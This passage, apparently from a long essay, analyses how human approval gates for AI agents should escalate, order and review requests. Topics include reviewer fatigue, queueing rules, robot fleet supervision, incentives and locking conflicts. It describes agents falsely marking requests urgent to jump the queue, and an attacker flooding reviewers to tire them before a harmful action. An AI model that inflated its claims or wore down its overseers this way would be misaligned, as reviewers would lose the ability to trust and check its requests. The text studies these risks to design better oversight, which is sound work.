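Pausing an action does less harm than refusing it if the action will still be useful later. Pausing also reduces the number of new requests if the agent stops working while it waits. But a paused action still needs a decision eventually, so pausing helps with a temporary rush and does little about a permanent shortage of reviewers.

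A rule that can refuse requests also needs a different measure of the value of a review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) provides one for social media platforms. In 2023, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. In the paper's model, software first decides whether to keep or remove a post, then separately decides whether to send it to a person who can reverse that decision. The value of a review is the loss that remains after the better of the two automatic decisions, keeping or removing the post.

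Applied to agents, this gives a result that a simple risk score would miss. Action A is equally likely to gain $1 or lose $1. Action B gains $10 nine times out of ten and loses $50 otherwise. A breaks even on average and B gains $4, so a gate that escalates borderline cases would escalate A. But always allowing A, or always refusing it, earns only $0.50 less on average than making the perfect decision each time. The better automatic decision for B is to allow it, which earns $5 less than perfect decisions would, so a review of B is worth ten times as much as a review of A.

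Lykouris and Weng also account for the queue in a simpler way than Wang and Rachev did two years later. Their rule counts the posts of the same type that are already waiting, and admits a new one if the avoidable loss times a weight exceeds that count. It uses no forecast of arrivals or table of future losses. They measure the rule's excess loss over an idealised benchmark with the same limited staff. If posts stay in view a hundred times as long, their upper bound on this excess grows about tenfold, while a system that relies only on AI or only on people can lose a hundred times as much.

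A platform can leave a post up while it waits for review and take it down afterwards. An AI agent's approval gate can let an action go ahead before review only if the action can be undone, and has to hold all other actions until they are reviewed.

### Several reviewers with different skills and limits

The experts in Wang and Rachev's model are interchangeable. Researchers in learning to defer, the branch of machine learning that trains software to decide which cases to hand to a person, have looked more closely at which person should get each case. But much of their work did not account for workload. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the best decision for each case considered alone is to send it to her, so she gets all of them.

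*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that limits how many cases each person receives per batch, for example per day. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about a case. A second estimates the same for each analyst, and it can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst judged each case. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions within those limits, with serious mistakes counting for more.

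Considering a whole batch of requests before assigning them can improve decisions even when there are only two. Suppose one request concerns a database and the other ordinary code, and two engineers can review one each. The first engineer judges 95% of database requests and 90% of code requests correctly, while the second judges 60% and 88% correctly. If the code request arrives first and goes to the first engineer, who is better at judging code, the second gets the database request, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.50. Swapping the assignments raises it to 1.83.

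Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that an alert system had flagged as possible fraud. With DeCCaF, wrong decisions cost 8.4% less on average than with competing methods. DeCCaF was clearly better in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth it did not clearly beat random assignment. The nine analysts were simulated, and their error rates did not depend on how many cases they had already seen.

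A daily limit also doesn't penalize waiting within the day. That suits fraud alerts better than agents that need an answer in minutes, because a solver that must act on each request quickly has few to compare. Alves and colleagues also note that the best analyst gets the hardest cases, so she may look worse than her coworkers in an evaluation. They suggest sending everyone some randomly chosen cases to allow a fair comparison.

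### Learning from the requests that people review

All of these rules depend on an estimate of how risky each kind of action is, and most of the evidence for that estimate comes from reviews. If the first few requests to edit configuration files turn out to be harmless, the gate starts to allow later ones without review and gets no more evidence about them, even if the early estimate was wrong. Escalating more requests would produce more evidence, but only once a reviewer reaches them, and it would also lengthen the queue.

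Lykouris and Weng showed that assuming the highest plausible benefit from each review, a common approach in this kind of problem, is not enough. That approach counts a review's value for the case at hand but ignores what the system can learn from it about later cases. Their system therefore has a separate place for posts that are worth reviewing mainly for what it can learn from them. Reviewers see a post in that place before any others, but it holds only one post at a time, so learning can't take up all the reviewers' time.

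*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the newest work in this line, studies a language model that answers questions and attaches a confidence level to each answer. The system passes a question to an expert if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined burden of the review and the future waiting it causes. Wang and Rachev use the same comparison, but in this paper the system must learn while it runs how often the model is right at each confidence level.

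Saketos and colleagues solve this by having the system use, for each confidence level, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the completed reviews. With their formula and a run of 50,000 questions, if nine of the first ten answers at a confidence level were right, the system estimates its accuracy at only about 16%. At the same success rate, the estimate rises to 68% after 100 reviews and about 84% after 1,000. The system therefore escalates many questions at first, unless the queue is already so long that another review isn't worthwhile, and fewer as evidence accumulates.

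The tests of the method covered school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered every escalated question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. These tests assumed that every expert answer was correct, and Lykouris and Weng's model assumes the same of its reviews.

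A company that follows this logic would keep sending its reviewers a few actions that the gate would otherwise allow. These reviews take up scarce time, but without them the company can't tell whether the gate's low risk scores are still right.

### Reviewers who tire

Wang and Rachev's model assumes that human accuracy is constant. They list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for approval requests. Suppose the engineer gets tired and starts approving requests after ten seconds without reading them. She could then clear 360 an hour, so the queue would nearly always be empty. In the earlier example, the shadow price when nothing is pending would fall from $3 to about five cents. The threshold would fall with it, and the gate would send her even more requests.

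*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that tracks how many cases a person has already judged. It models human accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, then declining along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The software learns by trial and error which cases to hand over, within a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the work. It takes into account that, after the warm-up, each case it hands over makes the person less accurate on the next.

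Tests of FALCON used four collections of images, including tissue samples and photographs of everyday objects, and measured accuracy averaged over all ways of dividing the work between AI and person. On the photographs, tracking fatigue helped more when the person tired faster. When every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 points if the person hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

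The people in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with a curve based on real measurements, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and FALCON still outperformed the alternatives. But the software applied that curve to a simulated person classifying other images. The model also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so the software can limit the reviewer's fatigue only by sending her fewer cases. In Savla and Frazzoli's model, by contrast, the operator works faster after a pause.

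Turan applied the same idea to coding agents. If ℓ is the number of requests a reviewer has received and C is the number she can handle with full attention, the probability that she catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25 her reliability starts to fall after the 25th request and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th.

The simulation used 125 actions. Turan labelled 42 of them by hand as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan then varied the escalation threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the gate never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

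| Requests handled with full attention (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the gate escalates all 125 actions and C is 25, the reviewer handles about half of them at her lowest reliability. If it escalates 64%, she gets 80 requests and handles only about 16 at that level. Some dangerous actions get through among the 45 the gate no longer escalates, but she catches more of the dangerous ones that reach her. When Turan left out fatigue and counted a missed dangerous action as far worse than a false alarm, the policy with the lowest expected loss for the same scores was to escalate nearly everything.

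So escalating more requests can make a system less safe. Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60% and an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Escalating it catches 0.06 dangerous actions on average. But if five more dangerous actions will arrive while her reliability is still falling, and the extra review makes each of them two percentage points more likely to slip through, escalating also lets through 0.10 on average. The gate should therefore not escalate this action. It should escalate an action with a 50% chance of being dangerous, because the average gain would be 0.30.

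The argument also requires a risk score that is better than chance. If the score is unrelated to danger, the actions that the gate allows are as dangerous on average as the ones it escalates. Even an exhausted reviewer who catches one in five dangerous actions is then better than no review, and escalating everything catches the most. An organisation that has just deployed a new kind of agent and does not yet know which of the agent's actions are risky may be close to this situation. It would do better to run fewer agents than to escalate a smaller share of their actions.

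An attacker who can make agents send many harmless requests can also use them to tire a reviewer before a harmful one arrives.

Turan's numbers should not guide anyone's settings. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The set of actions is small, deliberately full of hard cases and labelled by one person. Turan tested whether others would agree on what is risky, but the reviewers were three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and the pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe while the cautious one accepted 45. This shows that a language model's judgement of risk depends heavily on its instructions, but it does not measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

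The assumed reviewer also makes no mistakes when she is fresh. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session, so for people like them, filtering requests to preserve attention would solve only part of the problem.

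## Deciding whose request is reviewed first

Even when a gate escalates only the right actions, several requests can be pending at once, and someone has to choose which one the reviewer takes first. The order determines which agents are idle and for how long, though it doesn't give the reviewer more time. If requests marked urgent go first, agents also have a reason to exaggerate their urgency.

### Order of arrival, short reviews first and the c-mu rule

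Reviewing requests in order of arrival is simple and hard to manipulate, but one long review holds up all the short ones behind it. Computer scientists call this head-of-line blocking, and *Justitia* (2025) lists it among the problems that arise when AI agents share processors.

The reviewer can instead take short requests first. In the earlier example, a reviewer receives 24 requests an hour, of which 90% need one minute and 10% need eight. If she takes them in order of arrival, they wait an average of 4.6 minutes. If she always takes one-minute requests before eight-minute ones, the short requests wait an average of 2.3 minutes and the long ones 7.1, and the overall average falls to 2.8. Reordering shifts delay from short requests to long ones without removing any work, so the average wait, weighted by review length, is the same under both orders.

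Short requests may be unimportant, so the c-mu rule considers both length and importance. Here c is the harm from delaying a request by an hour, and μ (mu) is the number of such requests the reviewer could finish in an hour. She reviews the request with the highest c × μ first.

Suppose request A costs $60 an hour to delay and takes ten minutes to review, while request B costs $30 an hour to delay and takes two minutes. Each request's score is its hourly delay cost multiplied by the number of such reviews that fit in an hour, so A scores 60 × 6 = 360 and B scores 30 × 30 = 900. B goes first even though A costs twice as much to delay. With B first, the delay costs $1 for B, which is done after two minutes, and $12 for A, which is done after twelve, for a total of $13. With A first, the delay costs $10 for A and $6 for B, for a total of $16.

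The reasoning works for any two neighbours in a queue. Putting A first makes B wait ten more minutes, which costs $5. Putting B first makes A wait two more minutes, which costs $2. So B should go first whenever

B's hourly cost × A's review time > A's hourly cost × B's review time

and this is the same as B having the higher c × μ. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one pair of neighbours that could swap places and save money. The rule also gives the lowest long-run average cost when requests keep arriving at random, provided that the cost of delay rises in a straight line with time and the reviewer finishes every review she starts.

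The order of review depends on how much is lost by waiting, through an idle agent, a missed deadline, or harm that the held action would have prevented. This loss is different from the risk that made the gate escalate the action. A command to delete a customer table is dangerous, but it does no damage while the gate holds it.

### Strict priority and requests that never get reviewed

Many systems use fixed classes, such as urgent and ordinary, and take every urgent request before any ordinary one. Suppose the reviewer again receives 24 requests an hour, but each review now takes two minutes on average, with exponentially distributed times. Delay costs $6 a minute for the one request in five that is urgent and $1 a minute for the rest. If the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, they wait eight minutes on average. With two classes, urgent requests wait an average of 1.9 minutes and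 ordinary ones 9.5, and the average cost of waiting falls from $16.00 to $9.90 per request.

If urgent requests rise to 12 an hour while ordinary ones stay at about 19, the total is about 31 an hour, and the reviewer can handle only 30. Urgent requests still wait just over three minutes, so a dashboard that shows only those would not show the problem. The backlog builds up entirely among ordinary requests, growing by about one an hour. If urgent requests alone reach 30 an hour, the reviewer has no time for ordinary ones, a condition called starvation.

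Letting priority rise with waiting time keeps urgent requests from delaying ordinary ones indefinitely. If an urgent request gains six points a minute and an ordinary one gains one, an ordinary request that has waited an hour has 60 points and goes ahead of any urgent request less than ten minutes old. As long as the reviewer can keep up with the total load, every request eventually reaches the front. If she can't, all waits grow, including those for urgent requests, and the rule only spreads the shortage more evenly.

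Operating systems solved similar problems decades ago, and *HiveMind* (2026) applies their methods, including priorities and limits on how many processes run at once, to AI agents that compete for access to a model. A processor can switch to a more urgent job with almost no overhead, but a reviewer who switches has to rebuild her understanding of the first request when she returns, so reviewers have good reason to finish what they start. Experiments with people supervising robots have also compared different orders for handling requests.

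### What happens when urgency is misjudged

The cost is $9.90 only if every label is correct. If the software recognises 70% of urgent requests and wrongly marks 20% of ordinary ones as urgent, the cost rises to $12.63, which still achieves a little over half of the possible saving. But a mislabelled urgent request waits 10.5 minutes, longer than it would without classes.

Li and Glazebrook (2011) found only two earlier contributions on controlling queues with classification errors. The older one, Van der Zee and Theil's *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961), recommends a third, middle class for customers whose type is uncertain. The other, Argon and Ziya's *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (2009), mostly assumes that each customer comes with a signal equal to the probability that the customer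 belongs to the type that should go first. Argon and Ziya prove that if costs rise linearly with waiting time, more classes are always better, and that serving the customer with the highest signal beats any fixed number of classes.

This conclusion did not hold in Argon and Ziya's simulations when the harm from waiting grew quadratically, with each extra minute doing more harm than the one before. Serving the highest signal first performed poorly, while using two classes did well. This is probably because a fine ranking leaves the customers at the bottom with very long waits, and the harm grows fastest late in a wait. Delaying an approval request can easily do this kind of harm, for example when a held security fix becomes more valuable as an attack spreads. An organisation that doesn't trust its urgency scores may therefore do better with two broad classes than with a ranking from 0 to 100.

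The reviewer could also look at each request briefly to judge its urgency before choosing the order. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) studies when this is worthwhile. The extra look can easily take too much time. In the example, spending fifteen seconds on it per request raises the reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 90%. Even if it revealed every request's urgency perfectly, the average cost of waiting would be about $20 per request, compared with $16 for working in order of arrival. Triage makes more sense if software or a second person does it.

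### Dividing operators among a fleet of robots

Companies that run warehouse robots and self-driving cars faced the same allocation problem before AI agents became common. Their operators can approve a robot's actions or steer it themselves.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of methods for robot fleets that learn from this help. All robots run the same control program, and every human correction becomes training data for it. At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends free operators to the unassisted robots with the highest scores. Operators must help a robot for a minimum time before they can be reassigned. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

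Their own version ranks stuck robots first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots likely to get stuck soon. But early in training it leaves stuck robots idle, because the program is still so poor that freed robots would soon get stuck again. Operators spend that time teaching instead.

Hoque and colleagues measured the return on human effort, which is roughly the number of completed tasks divided by the time people spent helping. In simulations where ten fully trained AI programs supervised 100 robots, the team's method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test, two members of the research team supervised four robot arms that pushed a block, and the method again came first, but by a small margin.

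The advantage also depends on the task, and sending help where it seems most urgent doesn't always teach the robots the most. The researchers ran the trained fleets without further steering by supervisors. On a difficult task, turning a cube with a robot hand, robots trained with randomly assigned supervisors succeeded 7,360 times, compared with 6,033 for the proposed method. On a walking task, the figures were 746 for random assignment and 771 for the proposed method.

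Two of the sensitivity tests are relevant to approval queues. On the two walking tasks, going from 25 to 50 supervisors for 100 robots barely increased the work done, and ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort. With one supervisor, robots got stuck faster than the supervisor could free them. Making supervisors stay with a robot for five time steps also gave a better return than letting them leave after one step or keeping them for twenty or more. The advantage of five steps over one supports protecting reviewers from constant switching, although the simulated supervisors lost no time when they switched.

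In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) assume the probabilities are known instead of learning them. Each robot works through a series of tasks and may get stuck at any of them. An operator's help changes a robot's chances of success, and a stuck robot cannot continue without it. Finding the best allocation for the whole fleet soon becomes impractical because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of robots.

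Their solution is to treat each robot separately and imagine that an operator's help has a price. At a low price, almost any robot is worth helping, but as the price rises, helping a given robot eventually becomes no better than leaving it alone. The price at which this happens is the robot's Whittle index, and the operators help the robots with the highest indices. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit, because the robots' situations keep changing even when nobody is helping them.

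In a simple case, the index can be worked out by hand. Suppose a stuck robot costs c per time step, an operator frees it with probability μ per step, and it costs nothing afterwards. If future costs count for γ as much with each step further away (γ is a number just below 1), then

index = c × μ × γ / (1 − γ)

The last part is the same for all robots, so the ranking matches the c-mu rule. The Whittle index extends this ranking to robots that are still working but might soon need help.

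Dahiya and colleagues tested their method in simulations. With up to four robots and two operators, where they could calculate the best possible policy, their method's penalty was at most 1.13 times that policy's. In larger fleets, the method beat three simpler types of rule, and helping only robots that were already stuck did worst. For nine robots and three operators, the method chose an allocation in about two millionths of a second, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

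The index exists only if raising the penalty for using help never makes help worthwhile for a robot that did without it at a lower penalty. This condition held in 940 to 999 of 1,000 random test cases, depending on how much weight the model gave to future outcomes. The larger difficulty for AI agents is that someone has to know how likely each agent is to fail with and without help. The model also assumes that the robots don't affect each other.

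### Later work and the limits of ranking agents one by one

Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) allows for supervisors who would each handle a robot differently. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), software predicts trouble and calls a person to watch the robot before it fails. *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses how to identify which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need a remote operator and how to explain their situation quickly.

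In the newest study, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider several AI agents that each lack a piece of information, such as a specification for a purchase. An agent can search old records, ask the person they all share, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers prove that no rule based only on each agent's own situation is always optimal, which casts doubt on the idea of giving each agent a score.

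A fixed priority score for each agent cannot always give the cheapest order, because the best order for two agents can change when a third is waiting. Suppose agents X and Y each cost $3 a minute when idle but have two minutes of other work left, while agent Z costs $1 a minute and is already idle. Each answer takes the reviewer one minute. If only X and Z are waiting, the reviewer should answer Z first, because X has other work to do. The same is true of Y and Z. But if all three are waiting, answering Z first costs $4, because Z is idle for one minute and so is either X or Y. Answering Z last costs $3, because only Z is idle, for three minutes.

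Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and use these figures to estimate the cost of each plan. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cost 18% to 31% less than three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a case study in which language-model agents handled purchases. The method assumes that the chances of finding an answer in the records are known and that the person's answers are always right. The researchers could compare it with the optimum only in small cases, so its advantage over simple rules in a queue of fifty is unknown.

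### When agents exaggerate

In these systems, software that monitors each robot assigns its priority score. An AI agent, however, often writes its own request, including why the action matters. If its training or instructions reward it for finishing tasks, and urgent requests are reviewed first, it has an incentive to call every request urgent.

In the example with two classes, one ordinary agent that falsely claims urgency cuts its wait from 9.5 minutes to 1.9. If every agent does the same, all requests are in one class and everyone waits eight minutes. Ordinary agents still wait slightly less than when all were honest, so they have no reason to return to honesty. Urgent requests wait eight minutes instead of 1.9. Pausing low-priority agents during overload would give agents another reason to claim high priority.

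The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have seen something similar from people who use AI. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in a talk that "that's why every report is labeled critical" (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, he complained that people who report flaws try too hard to present whatever they find as a critical vulnerability.

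The label had become uninformative just as the number of worthless reports was growing. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. The team therefore had to read roughly three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw.

The curl project tried several remedies. It asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended its rewards in January 2026 and moved reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. On 4 February, only days after the change, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might not make much difference. Money can't be the only motive, because another developer at his talk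 had seen reports rise by 600% in a project that had never paid for any.

### Tolls for joining the queue

Pinhas Naor showed in 1969 that people who can see a queue and choose whether to join it will join too often, because each considers their own wait but ignores the delay they cause for those who come later. A toll for joining can correct this.

Suppose an approval is worth $6 to an agent, each minute of waiting costs it $0.30, and each review takes two minutes. The agent gains by joining the queue if no more than nine requests are already in it. With 24 potential requests an hour, the total benefit to all agents is highest if they join only when there are three or fewer. A toll between $3.00 and $3.60 leads self-interested agents to follow that limit. This raises the net value from about $87 to $98 an hour, counting the toll as a transfer rather than a loss.

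Naor's toll limits how many agents join the queue, but a surcharge for priority can also reveal which agents are in a hurry. In the example with two classes, claiming urgency saves 7.6 minutes, which is worth $7.60 to an ordinary agent and about $46 to an urgent one. Any surcharge between those amounts therefore leads each agent to choose the class it belongs in. Economists have mostly studied such prices for firms that sell priority. Afèche, Baron and colleagues, in *Pricing and Prioritizing Time-Sensitive Customers*, compare a firm's best policy when it knows its customers' types with its best policy when it doesn't. *Priority Pricing in Queues with a Continuous Distribution of Customer Valuations* (2016) finds that a firm typically earns more from a menu of priority prices than from a single price. An approval gate has a different aim, and the agent willing to pay the most may not be the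 one whose delay does the most harm.

Tolls also discourage honest requests. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 if the bug is real. Reporters would make money only if they were right more than half the time. At curl's earlier rate of one real bug in six reports, the average reporter would have lost $6.67 per report, so the charge might have kept out many of the people who found real flaws. At an approval gate, a toll could tempt an agent to look for a route around the gate or to bundle ten actions into one request. The gate's own rules therefore have to determine which actions need approval, so that the toll affects only the order in which requests are reviewed.

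### Quotas and review budgets

A company can also give each agent a fixed number of "urgent" labels per day, or a fixed number of minutes of review. An agent that uses up its labels on trivial requests has none left when it needs one. Economists have proved that the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of similar decisions grows, if claimants must make each kind of claim as often as it is known to be true on average.

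A day may be too short a period for a quota on urgent labels to work well. If an agent sends 20 requests a day and each has a 20% chance of being urgent, it will average four urgent requests a day. With four labels, it will have too few on 37% of days and at least one left over on 41%. Quotas work worst when many emergencies happen at once, such as when a failed login service affects every agent.

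An agent that can start other agents can increase its quota by doing so, much as banned curl reporters got around their bans by opening new accounts. The quota should therefore be assigned to the person or team that runs the agents.

### Checking some of the claims

In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied how to choose which of several claimants gets an item when nobody pays, everyone wants it, and checking a claim uses resources. The best rule names one claimant as the favourite and sets a threshold. If nobody else claims a value above the threshold, the favourite gets the item without a check. Otherwise, the person in charge checks the highest claim, and that claimant gets the item only if the claim is true, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

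For example, three agents are competing for the next review. The value of reviewing each promptly is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and a check costs $8. The threshold is then $40. After the cost of checks, the rule yields $67.60 on average, compared with $67.00 for always checking the highest claim and $50.00 for picking an agent without any checks. Being able to check therefore accounts for $17.00 of the $17.60 gain, and having a favourite adds the remaining $0.60.

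The proof covers a single item and a check that always finds the truth. But in an approval queue, an agent that loses can ask again a minute later, and checking uses the reviewer time that the agents are competing for. Random checks with penalties take less of that time. If the reviewer audits one urgent claim in ten, the penalty for a false claim has to exceed $76 to outweigh the $7.60 that an ordinary agent gains from it.

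A reviewer can often tell whether a request marked urgent really was urgent by reading it, so much of this checking takes no extra work. By then the request has already moved ahead of others, but if the claim was false, the system can give less weight to the agent's later claims. It should not penalize single mistakes harshly, or agents may understate real emergencies.

### A charge for review capacity that ignores content

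*Flow-by-Flow*, the 2026 proposal by Hiroki Naito that also defined the coverage ratio, combines a charge with a quota. It is about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submissions easy to produce. It is meant to limit the load on reviewers without judging the quality of submissions, because that judgement would either take up reviewers' time or depend on an AI that can be wrong.

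The design counts features that tend to make a review longer, which for a patent might be claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the median in past submissions, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results to get a score. A patent with twice the median in all three features scores 8, while one with ten times the median in one feature and very little of the others scores 10. The institution can also give each feature a different weight. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week, and anything unfinished moves to the next week.

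*Flow-by-Flow* argues that a submission above a set score, or beyond the submitter's allowance, should require a person's time rather than a fee, because a fee high enough to limit rich submitters would exclude poor ones. In its example, an identified person waits at an office for a base period, such as two hours, which grows with the score. The person can't send an AI agent instead, because waiting is no burden to an agent. Naito does not recommend this version in practice and uses it only to show that such a requirement is possible.

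A wait like this would stop some of curl's worthless reports but not others. If a sender's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs them $60. That would deter someone whose report has a one-in-25 chance of earning $500, since the report is worth $20 to them on average. With the same chance of earning $10,000, the report would be worth $400 and they would wait.

*Flow-by-Flow* answers seven objections, four of which propose other remedies:

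- **More accurate AI will make review easier.** Naito replies that accuracy can increase the number of submissions. If applications triple and the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half. This is correct, but useful approvals would rise too, so the overall effect could still be good.
- **AI can check AI.** The reply is that someone must then verify the checker. That is weaker than it sounds, because a company can measure a checker's error rate on a sample without repeating every check.
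- **Institutions can hire more reviewers.** Hiring raises capacity roughly in a straight line, while the load can grow by a percentage each year. With 30% annual growth, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years.
- **Submitters can disclose their use of AI.** Nobody can verify this at scale. Curl's form supports the reply.

One objection is that everyone has a right to submit. Naito answers that this does not include a right to immediate processing. Another is that rich submitters can hire people to wait. Naito agrees that they can, but replies that they pay for the capacity they use, and admits that this does not remove the unfairness. The last objection is that superficial review is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Naito replies that in high-stakes fields the total number of serious failures matters, and it can rise even as the error rate falls.

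Evasion is a bigger problem than any of these. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In Naito's simulation, which used assumed ranges rather than measured inputs, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Most of this advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years. The limit on submissions per person was more durable than the score, but even with the full design, half of the demand exceeded capacity after ten years in the median case.

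The proposal suits curl better than a company's internal approval gate because it assumes that outsiders can submit as much as they like, whereas a company can run fewer of its own agents.

### Rational claimants and actual AI agents

The proofs about tolls, quotas and checks assume that claimants know how urgent their own requests are, understand the rules and act in their own interest. Any of these assumptions may be false for an AI agent. The agent loses nothing itself by waiting, and a toll changes its behaviour only if its training or instructions make it take the toll into account. It may also overstate urgency unintentionally, because it misjudges how much its task matters.

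None of the studies described here measured how often AI agents exaggerate to a reviewer, or whether any of these remedies stops them. Wang and colleagues' case study could not have shown agents exaggerating, because a central controller in their model decides which questions to submit. Curl's experience shows what people do when AI makes false claims easy to produce. Stenberg also said of AI models: "Ask it to make it sound really horrible, and it will do that." So a model can exaggerate when told to, but this doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted.

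A company can do much of the ordering without relying on agents' claims. Software can track which agents have stopped, how long similar reviews took and when deadlines expire, which is enough for a rough c-mu ranking. It can't always detect the harm a delay would do outside the system, such as to a customer locked out of an account. The company still depends on agents to report that harm, and it can judge how far to trust their reports by comparing them with what reviewers later find.

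## Requests that conflict, duplicate or depend on each other

Most rules for choosing and ordering requests treat each request separately. But two actions that are safe on their own can do damage together, so reviewers can judge each request correctly by itself and still end up with a broken system.

Suppose one agent asks to replace the "name" column in a company's customer table with two columns, for first and last names. An engineer searches the live code, finds nothing that reads the old column, and approves. A second agent asks to deploy new invoicing code that needs the old column. A colleague approves that request because the code passes its tests against the current database. Once both changes are made, every invoice fails because the old column is gone.

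Both reviewers were right about the system as it stood. If one action had finished before the other review began, the second reviewer would have seen the problem, because the tests would have failed or the search would have found the invoicing code. Database researchers call a result serializable if running the operations one at a time, in some order, would have produced it. Neither order would have produced the broken invoices, so this result isn't serializable.

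*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) records a similar failure between two agents that acted without reviewers on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. Three services were running a faulty software version. One agent listed them and then repaired them. The other had to create a trial copy of one service, and it read that service's version before the repair, so the copy ran the faulty version. The first agent left the copy alone because it hadn't existed when the agent made its list, and both agents reported success.

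In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are of this kind. A model reasons for seconds or minutes, while its actions often take milliseconds, so others have plenty of time to change what it has read before it acts. Waiting for a reviewer adds to that time. In the earlier queueing example, a decision took 10 minutes on average with 24 requests an hour and 60 minutes with 29. If something a request relies on changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes before the decision is one in seven with 24 requests an hour and one in two with 29.

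Requests can be related in four ways. They conflict if carrying out one makes the other wrong, as with the column and the invoicing code. They are duplicates if one makes the other unnecessary. A request depends on another if it works only once the other is done. Two actions can also be harmful together even though both work as intended.

### Locks that outlast the work

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something until the agent releases it. If agents must lock everything an action relies on before planning it, the database agent and the invoicing agent can't both plan around the old column. But an agent that asks for approval while holding a lock keeps others out for the whole review. If the review takes ten minutes, a table change that runs in five seconds blocks the table for about ten minutes.

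Agents that hold locks while awaiting approval can also block each other for ever, which is called a deadlock. At 10:00 the database agent locks the customer table and asks for approval. At 10:01 the invoicing agent locks the invoicing service and does the same. By 10:10 the reviewers have approved both requests. The database agent now needs the service, which it has to restart after the change, and the invoicing agent needs the table. Neither gives up its own lock until it has finished, so neither can continue. The approval screen shows nothing pending. (Robotaxis can get into a similar state on the road, and Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that it may be hard to undo if the system treats each car as independent.)

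One remedy is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. If leases last 15 minutes, the database agent loses its lock on the table at 10:15, the invoicing agent can proceed, and the database agent has to start again. The gate must also refuse any action from an agent whose lease has expired, because a slow agent may still try to finish. Choosing the length is difficult because short leases may expire before the reviewer decides, while long ones keep other agents waiting. In the earlier example, 22% of 15-minute leases would expire before a decision with 24 requests an hour, and 78% would with 29 an hour.

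A fixed locking order prevents deadlock without a timer. Suppose every agent must lock tables before services. The invoicing agent tries to lock the table first, finds that the database agent has it, and waits without holding anything. The database agent then locks the service, finishes and releases both. Agents can't wait in a circle, because one of them would have to hold a later item while it waited for an earlier one. However, agents often plan as they go. An agent that has locked a service and then discovers that it needs a table must release the service and start again.

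It is usually better to lock resources only after approval, for the few seconds the action takes. The system may have changed since the reviewer looked at it, so the gate has to check for changes before the action runs.

### Approvals that lapse

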